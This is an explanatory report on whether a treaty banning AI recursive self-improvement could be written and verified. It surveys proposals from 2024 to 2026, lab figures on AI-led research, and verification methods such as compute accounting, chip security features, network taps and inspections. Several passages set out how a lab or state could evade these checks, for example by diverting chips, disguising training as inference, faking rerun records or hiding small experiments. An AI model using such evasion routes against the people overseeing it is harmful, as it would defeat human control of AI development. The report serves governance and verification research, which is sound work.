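# Could an international ban on AI self-improvement be defined and verified?

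## What a ban would forbid and who has proposed one

An international ban on AI self-improvement would be an agreement among governments to prohibit or limit the use of AI systems to design and build more capable AI systems. No such agreement exists. A group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed a version in 2024. Since then, campaign groups, Nobel laureates and employees of AI companies have made related requests, some much weaker. The common fear is that a series of AI systems, each building a better successor, could leave people unable to understand or control the result.

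Any such ban faces two practical objections. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so lawyers may be unable to write a workable definition that separates self-improvement from ordinary software work. And a government or company that secretly broke the agreement might never be discovered.

### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model does its tasks well. In inference, the chips run a finished model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) writes and runs a program. The same chips can do both, so an inspector cannot tell just from seeing that a data centre is busy whether it is doing training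 or inference.

Compute means the processing that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. It is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do in good conditions, would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand such chips would need about twelve days. By 2025 developers had trained around thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, gives this estimate in the *Summary* of its draft treaty.

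### From assistance to self-improvement

AI can take part in AI research to different degrees. With AI assistance, a person does the research and hands small pieces to a model. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of researchers and engineers. They write the training code, run the experiments and interpret the results, with or without a person directing them. Full recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build a more capable successor, which then does the same.

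Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* traces the company's own progress along this path. Between 2023 and 2025, its engineers pasted in short snippets from chatbots. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and they now run code and take on hours of delegated work. The last stage, "closing the loop", has no date. Anthropic thinks it has not arrived, because people still choose which problems matter and which results to trust.

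No physical change marks the move from one stage to the next. The same agent may write the same code on the same chips, and the difference lies in who set the goal and who judged the outcome. Definitions also vary. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, uses the term for AI systems that take over "meaningful parts" of that work. No one has started by Anthropic's definition, but several companies arguably have by Nolan's. If a treaty used the phrase without choosing between the two, its parties would disagree from the first day about who was already in breach.

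### The proposals since 2024

The 2024 proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing that March, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, agreed on five "red lines". One of them, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance. This leaves a large exception, because the ban would not cover copying or improvement that a person approves and assists. The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That source is a press release from FAR.AI, the research group whose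 project hosted the meeting, so the reported enthusiasm is weak evidence of the Chinese government's position.

Later IDAIS meetings did not turn the red line into a treaty proposal. Gardels records in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the scientists in Venice asked that developers show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines. Judging by Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the 2026 London meeting concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the longer-term challenges.

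MIRI's researchers went furthest, publishing the full text of a treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and would ban or monitor the training and research that lead to it. Because self-improvement is one way to reach superintelligence, the researchers want to halt progress before anyone creates systems able to automate AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

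In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic instead asks for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development (work on the most capable models). It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but nobody has yet built the verification system this would require. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

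The same month, participants in a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican adopted the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Most of it concerns nuclear weapons, but one sentence, addressed to organisations and governments, rules out fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. A developer who could show that it had those means would satisfy the condition. The participants also asked for mechanisms to enable a coordinated slowdown of frontier development, which would cover far more activity than the conditional ban.

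Governments joined the discussion in September 2026, around the UN General Assembly, with a call for oversight. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by national leaders and ministers. They want mandatory testing of models before release, independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents, and talks about an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". The statement does not mention self-improvement. Its closest proposal is for this institution to convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, which the statement does not define.

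The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement stayed open for endorsement, and by the end of that week campaigners counted more than 27 heads of state and government in the coalition. There is no sign that either the United States or China has joined. President Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Xinhua, 2026). But the British prime minister, Andy Burnham,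 said he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

Company leaders briefed members of the Security Council the next day, amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Their requests were narrower than the warnings. Amodei proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to assess frontier models. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards and fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

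Campaign groups returned the focus to self-improvement. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, AI Safety Connect, the French group CeSIA and The Future Society welcomed the leaders' call and asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They want a common threshold, built from the limits that companies now set and judge for themselves, and an authority able to verify it. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) similarly asked countries, on behalf of the think tank the Future of Life Institute, to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately. Both statements cite the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had already urged companies to do so. Brakel also wants investment in hardware that could verify a "future" deal including both the United States and China. The three organisations and Brakel ask for a limit without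 specifying where it should lie.

On 9 November the Élysée published President Macron's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA complained that it was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Why the MIRI draft has two pillars

Most of these statements name a danger but don't specify how a ban would work. The MIRI draft is the exception, and it shows how much a working ban might have to cover. It combines controls on chips with restrictions on research because AI improves both when developers use more compute and when they find better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute.

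The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times that limit. The draft would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². States would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored facilities. MIRI prefers to begin with hardware because software is much harder to monitor, while chip production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to do so.

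Chip controls would become less effective over time unless their limits were tightened. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below the 10²² monitoring threshold in a little over four years. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would need to monitor home computers, which the researchers doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

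Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than anyone assumed when setting a threshold. This is the reason for the restrictions on research. They would cover methods that greatly raise general capability or cut the compute it requires, as well as work that would undermine verification, such as training spread over many scattered sites.

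Research restrictions alone would fail too, because a developer could run well-known methods on more chips. The two pillars also help to check each other. Inspectors at a monitored training run would look for unfamiliar algorithms, since a novel method would be evidence of restricted research elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues designed their controls mainly around training, which is a weakness for a ban on AI self-improvement because an AI agent doing research is a finished model being run. They acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control the running of finished models, by more invasive means. The draft, written in 2025, therefore fits best in a world where automated AI research has not got far.

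### Defining a violation and detecting one

Governments would need to write a workable ban and be able to catch violations, and solving one problem can make the other harder. A ceiling on FLOP is easy to define, and two hostile governments with the same records would calculate the same total. But the ceiling applies equally to runs designed by humans and by AI, and it misses self-improvement through many small experiments. The Rome Declaration's term "fully-automated" is much closer to what people fear, but it doesn't correspond to any quantity an inspector could measure, and a project might fall outside it if just one person signed off on the work.

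Anthropic distinguishes detection, which means noticing that a violation is under way, from verification, a higher standard that requires each party to be able to confirm that the others have actually stopped. The company considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many innocent uses, and whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic gives no estimates, so these reasons establish that the problem is real but not how large a secret project could grow before anyone noticed.

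The inspectors' task depends greatly on whether a violation happens at a declared site or a covert one. A declared site is a data centre or laboratory that a party has disclosed to inspectors. The inspectors start with an address, a number of chips and the owner's account of what those chips are doing, and they test that account. The owner may still cheat, for instance by passing off research agents as ordinary customer traffic, since both are inference, but the inspectors can return and check the account again.

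At a covert site, inspectors have no claim to check. Scher and colleagues point out that current verification methods require physical access, so inspectors must find the chips before they can learn anything about their use. Reporting software does not solve this problem, because an owner in hiding can decline to install it. The draft relies instead on intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. According to the draft, large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but governments might build them as they came to understand the stakes.

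The search also leaves little room for error, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. If a few thousand are enough for a dangerous project, inspectors could be watching millions of others and the danger would remain. A search that finds nothing may mean that there are no hidden chips or that inspectors looked in the wrong places. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and such a result would give neither much reason to drop that assumption.

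## Lab records and the problem of drawing a legal line

How much AI research AI systems already do depends on the measure used. At Anthropic in mid-2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code, led about a quarter of the research and development work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Whether a leading lab would already breach a ban depends on which of these measures, if any, the ban uses.

### What the companies have measured

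Before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, the share was over 80%. The company counts lines that reach production and that its records attribute to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines also came from automatic tools. Anthropic reported over 90% for September in a securities filing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), but that figure is for "code contributions" and may not be counted the same way.

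The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence about who does the research. If an engineer thinks of an experiment and Claude writes the code, Claude's share rises as much as if Claude had also thought of the experiment. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress either. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An October 2025 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research included a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

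In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more direct measure, an index of how much research and development AI performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company does each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded AI's role using the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

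On this scale, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of "collaborates" or above, and nothing reached AL5. The obvious weakness is that Claude also did the grading. In addition, at least 64% of the work must have been at "collaborates", just below "leads", so a slightly more generous reading of "leads" could raise the 26% figure substantially.

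OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The task lengths are estimates, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the rate can change just because they delegate different ones.

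In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI explained that an AI classifier had judged which tasks succeeded for an earlier set of figures, which excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

These figures don't measure how much faster the models themselves are improving. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the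 earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

Outsiders can't fully check even this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can check even less at other companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

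### Where the proposals draw the line

The Beijing scientists said that no AI system should improve itself without "human approval and assistance". The Rome Declaration rules out "fully-automated" recursive self-improvement where nobody has the means to monitor and halt it. Neither rule would forbid what the companies say they do today. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. The same criticism applies to the Rome wording, which might not apply until much of the acceleration had happened.

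Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research by subject, whether a person or an AI agent does the work. It chiefly covers what Scher and colleagues call "research that contributes to frontier AI development". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes controlled research, which authorities would monitor, from banned research, but leaves open which topics belong in each category.

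The companies' own safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do or how much it speeds up research. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined the "critical" level for self-improvement as either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

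Anthropic's experience shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report gave a central estimate of just under two but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, judging that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This disagreement arose between a company and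 evaluators it had invited in, and two rival governments would have more reason to disagree and probably less data.

In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that "recursively self-improve" and models that, without human direction, change their basic goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, had not seen the bill and took these terms from CNBC's account of a summary. The summary's terms do not specify how much human involvement would exempt a system from the ban.

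Two other ideas would restrict models more directly. One of Scher's proposals would prevent the development of any model capable of AI research, for example by capping code at 5% of a model's training data. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published a suggestion on his blog that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could use it for that work.

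### One project under every test

Suppose an engineer at a leading lab asks an AI agent to make the company's next model cheaper to train. Over a weekend, the agent rewrites the training code to run faster, generates new training data, runs two hundred small experiments and proposes what to try next. On Monday the engineer reads a summary and approves the proposal.

With each new model, Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would speed up by much less.

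In another Anthropic project, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves. Using about $18,000 of compute, they recovered 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, much as the engineer does in the example.

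| Test | The engineer's project | Ordinary software work |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval (Beijing) | Allowed, because the engineer approved it | Allowed |
| Full automation without means to monitor or halt (Rome) | Allowed, because a person set the goal and can stop the agent | Allowed |
| Subject of research (MIRI draft) | Mostly covered, whoever does it | Partly covered, since general speed-ups also help training |
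| Capability threshold (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Depends on the model or the lab's overall pace | Covered if the rule restricts every use of the model |
| Recursive self-improvement (Khanna bill) | Unclear without a definition | Probably allowed |
| Code at most 5% of training data (Scher) | Prevented if the cap leaves no agent capable of it | Affected, because coding models get worse for everyone |
| No frontier work with the top-ranked model (Willison) | Covered only if the agent runs on that model | Allowed |

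Under the Beijing test, whether the project is legal depends largely on how long an approval lasts. If the engineer's instruction on Friday covers the whole weekend, the agent can make hundreds of decisions under it. If each experiment needs its own approval, the project becomes illegal as soon as the agent starts the second one. The scientists' wording doesn't settle this, but a treaty could.

The subject test gives different answers for different steps. A new training algorithm is clearly research that contributes to frontier AI. Making an existing algorithm run faster on the same chips is closer to routine engineering, although it lets the lab train a stronger model for the same money. The training data might improve a customer-service product or the model's general reasoning. The agent's proposal for the next experiment may be the most valuable part of the weekend's work, even though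 it is only a page of text.

The 5% cap is easy to get around, despite its apparent precision. Because it limits a proportion, a developer training on 20 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) could still include a trillion tokens of code. The cap would also not affect existing agents. Willison's suggestion depends on a public ranking, and a lab can keep its strongest model off that ranking by not releasing the model.

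The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system making itself "meaningfully more capable" and then using the improved version to make further improvements. Under this definition, the project in the example is part of a loop if, after Monday, the lab trains the new model and uses it as the agent for the next round, but not if the improvements only make a finished product cheaper to run. The definition excludes most ordinary software work but covers much of normal AI development, because leading labs already use their current models to help build the next ones.

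IST acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, its AI security research director, asks how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations are a promising place to draw a treaty line because they are much easier to check than whether self-improvement has "begun". A lab can write down which models may start training runs, how many experiments they may run between approvals and whether a new model may join the next round, and an inspector can compare these rules with the lab's logs.

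### Evadable or too broad

The table supports a serious objection to any ban. The tests that clearly exclude ordinary software also allow the engineer's project, at least after a small change such as switching to the second-ranked model, while the tests that cover the project cover much else too. A company could satisfy a rule requiring human approval by paying someone to approve everything, and could evade a ban on full automation the same way. A rule broad enough to prevent this might cover an engineer who makes a chatbot respond faster, because the same code can speed up training. Now that AI writes most of the code at a lab such as Anthropic, a ban on AI assistance in AI development would stop nearly all of the lab's work.

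Lawyers have dealt with dual-use activities by banning a purpose. Chlorine, for example, purifies water but has also killed soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals such as chlorine as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. A large stock with no plausible civilian use is therefore evidence of a violation, even if nobody admits to one. An AI agreement could similarly ban using agents to develop a more capable general-purpose successor, and treat the kind and number of experiments as evidence of intent.

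The comparison is weaker for a narrow ban. A pesticide company has no commercial reason to make nerve gas, but an AI lab's main business is building better models. If the ban stopped only AI systems from building them, the forbidden purpose and the permitted one would be the same, and inspectors would again have to determine whether people or AI did the work. Under a general halt such as MIRI's, labs could keep serving existing models but could not develop stronger ones, so experiments aimed at a successor would stand out. A ban defined by purpose therefore works best as part of a much wider agreement than most campaigners for limits on self-improvement have asked for.

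Measurable proxies avoid arguments about intent. Everyone can read a speed limit, even though it doesn't define dangerous driving and some people drive dangerously below it. Candidates include FLOP per training run, total compute for experiments, the number of experiments an agent may run between human approvals, and the share of work that AI leads. A FLOP limit is the most robust of these, although small experiments would fall below it. Anthropic's 26% would make a poor legal limit in its present form because the company's own model does the grading. An outside evaluator could grade the same tasks, but METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much a result can depend on method even with good access, so a treaty would have to specify the method as well as the limit.

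Governments could also license and monitor work that is neither clearly permitted nor banned, as the MIRI draft does with controlled research. Khanna's proposed agency would similarly license training and deployment. In the weekend project, an authority might allow faster versions of known training code, require the lab to register its experiments beforehand, and forbid it to use the results in a more capable successor. Doing uncertain work without a licence would be a violation, whether or not the work turned out to be self-improvement. Labs would then gain much less by relabelling a project, because they would have to register innocent work too.

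Even an imprecise legal line could deter most researchers. Scher expects criminalisation to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the estimate speculative and it depends on credible enforcement. Licensing each experiment separately would soon overwhelm human officials, because by August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Officials would have to license whole research programmes instead, and the United States and China would need to agree on how much an agent could change within a programme before the lab had to apply again.

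## Designs for checking declared chips and laboratories

A licence for a research programme is only useful if inspectors can tell whether the lab is complying with it. At a declared site, they need to find out how much computing the chips did and what it was for. Engineers have better tools for measuring the amount than for identifying the purpose. This is a problem for a ban on self-improvement because a few chips can do a lot of research.

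### Compute accounting

Compute accounting works like a financial audit. Inspectors register every chip at a site and calculate how much computing the chips could have done over some period. They then subtract the work that the owner has declared and that they have managed to confirm. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden project, the site passes. The capacity calculation is simple:

capacity = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

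Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Scher and colleagues use as their standard, so an effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a utilisation of about 40%. At that speed, a site with 100,000 H100 equivalents can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

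Suppose the owner secretly diverts 1% of this, or 1,000 chips. Over the 90 days, the hidden project would get about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run. It would pass the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in seven hours and the ceiling in 29 days. The 1,000 chips are more than sixty times the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. States would update their chip registers every 90 days, so the whole project could fit between two updates. The draft therefore also provides for continuous on-site monitoring.

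Inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of this one site's capacity to keep the unexplained remainder below the ceiling. That is very hard when utilisation is an estimate. If they assume 40% and the true figure is 41%, they miss nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The number format also matters, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. They would need five years at the speed in the example.

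Chips can also perform more computation than an honestly declared training run needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP but makes the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeat some calculations to save memory. A dishonest owner could claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra capacity for something else.

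Inspectors can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The owner saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen segments on computers that both sides trust and compare the results, which takes far less compute than the original run. However, an owner might be able to fabricate records that pass this test without having done the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such fakes among the unsolved problems.

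Scher and Thiergart rated the readiness of each method. "High" means that they knew of no major technological obstacle, "medium" that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary advance in a year, and "low" that the project is very difficult technically or politically. They rated both compute accounting and partial rerunning as medium, and estimated that accounting would take less than a year to put into practice and rerunning would take one to five years. These estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

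### Telling training from inference

Inspectors would have less to account for if they could show that some chips could not join a large training run. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while chips answering questions exchange little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables with cameras and visits, without reading any code. The pair rate this method highly and estimate that it could be ready in less than a year. However, it would interfere with models that produce images or video, and new ways of training over slow connections might defeat it.

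Power use can also help inspectors distinguish training from inference, because the two draw power in different patterns. An owner could disguise training by running it perhaps 20% less efficiently, a loss a government could easily accept. Inspectors could make this harder by watching the owner run approved code, recording the power pattern, and later checking for departures from it. Scher and Thiergart rate this method's readiness as high, at less than two years, but inspectors would need to see the code again whenever the workload changed substantially.

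The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three conditions, any one of which would make its author confident that checks on inference could substantially slow training: inspectors account for more than 95% of computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so precisely that almost no hidden data could pass through them. The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

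Even perfect checks of this kind would reveal little about what research the chips were used for, because research agents run as inference and many experiments are small. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took about 10²¹ FLOP or less to develop. At the speed assumed above, a 128-chip pod could do that much computation in five and a half hours. A lab could therefore prove that it had done no large training run even if its agents had finished hundreds of useful experiments.

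Verification researchers at first gave this problem less attention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focused on unauthorised AI development and left detecting banned uses, including AI research, to future work.

### Six layers of checks

No single method is reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues combine six layers of checks that fail in different ways. The table gives the main assumption behind each layer. Its years for the three technical layers are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the closest mechanisms they rated, because Baker and colleagues list the remaining work but set no timetable.

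| Layer | What inspectors would observe | What they must assume | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's signed record of the code, data and models it used | Neither the owner nor the manufacturer has compromised the chip | Medium, 1–5 years for tamper-proof chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The taps see enough traffic, and inspectors can decrypt it | Medium, 2–5 years |
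| Analog sensors, with partial rerunning | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Inspectors can repeat the declared work and predict its power use | Medium, under 1 year for accounting and 1–5 years for rerunning |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Someone who knows of a violation will come forward | Needs no new technology |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | Staff cannot all lie convincingly | Needs no new technology |
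| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Agencies can get inside the project | Already in use, with uncertain effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues designed this system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a research project using a few dozen chips could fall outside it. They think two of the layers, chip features and network taps, might also catch small-scale use of a powerful model, because these could reveal the code and data directly. A small project could hide within the margins of error of analog sensors, and it involves few people who might reveal it. Chip features and network taps are therefore the layers best suited to catching automated AI research, but they are among the slowest to build.

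The strongest network taps would require engineers to redesign the hardware that connects chips. Simpler taps could be placed further from the chips, but would miss much of the traffic. Analog sensors are easier to add to an existing data centre, although precise measurements might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Each government would also need to know that the other had not built spying equipment into the devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments agree on a simple public design, watch the devices being made, and take a random sample apart.

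### Features built into chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms could make some of this monitoring automatic. A 2024 RAND study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues discussed chips that could communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of others, and offline licensing, in which a chip works only while its owner has a valid licence from a regulator. Scher and Thiergart describe a later design that puts a separate security processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that a version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

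Some components already exist. Nvidia's H100 includes Confidential Computing, which can let two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Developers have also released a limited tool that certifies which code and data produced a model.

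A cooperative pilot is a much easier test than a treaty, under which the chips' owner might be a government trying to defeat their security features. Baker and colleagues doubt that current features are strong enough to withstand that. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Kulp and Lennart Heim, another RAND researcher who works on AI chips, helped write this assessment, so the doubts come partly from people who helped develop the idea.

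Chips that companies already own are a further problem. Replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost around $120 billion at $30,000 each. Adding security devices to existing chips would be cheaper, but inspectors would have to find the chips first. Scher and colleagues think this could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. They also repeat a 2024 estimate that developing secure chip features would take two to five years. In late 2025 they wrote that they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so most of that time was still needed.

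Chinese chips limit what the United States could achieve alone. American law can require Nvidia to add a feature, but it does not give Washington the same power over Huawei. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A system that monitored only Nvidia chips would miss this work.

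The MIRI draft avoids the gap in principle by counting all AI chips by their performance, whoever makes them. It lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 among its examples of clusters that states would have to declare. Inspectors could count Huawei's chips and monitor them with cameras as easily as Nvidia's. Security features inside the chips would be harder to trust, because American inspectors would need to examine Huawei's design and Chinese inspectors Nvidia's. Both governments could more easily approve external sensors.

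### Inspecting the research itself

Inspectors need access to the lab as well as its chips to learn whether an AI agent was working on a customer's software or on the lab's next model. Article IX of the MIRI draft would have each government create an agency to explain the research restrictions to scientists, punish violations and handle accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

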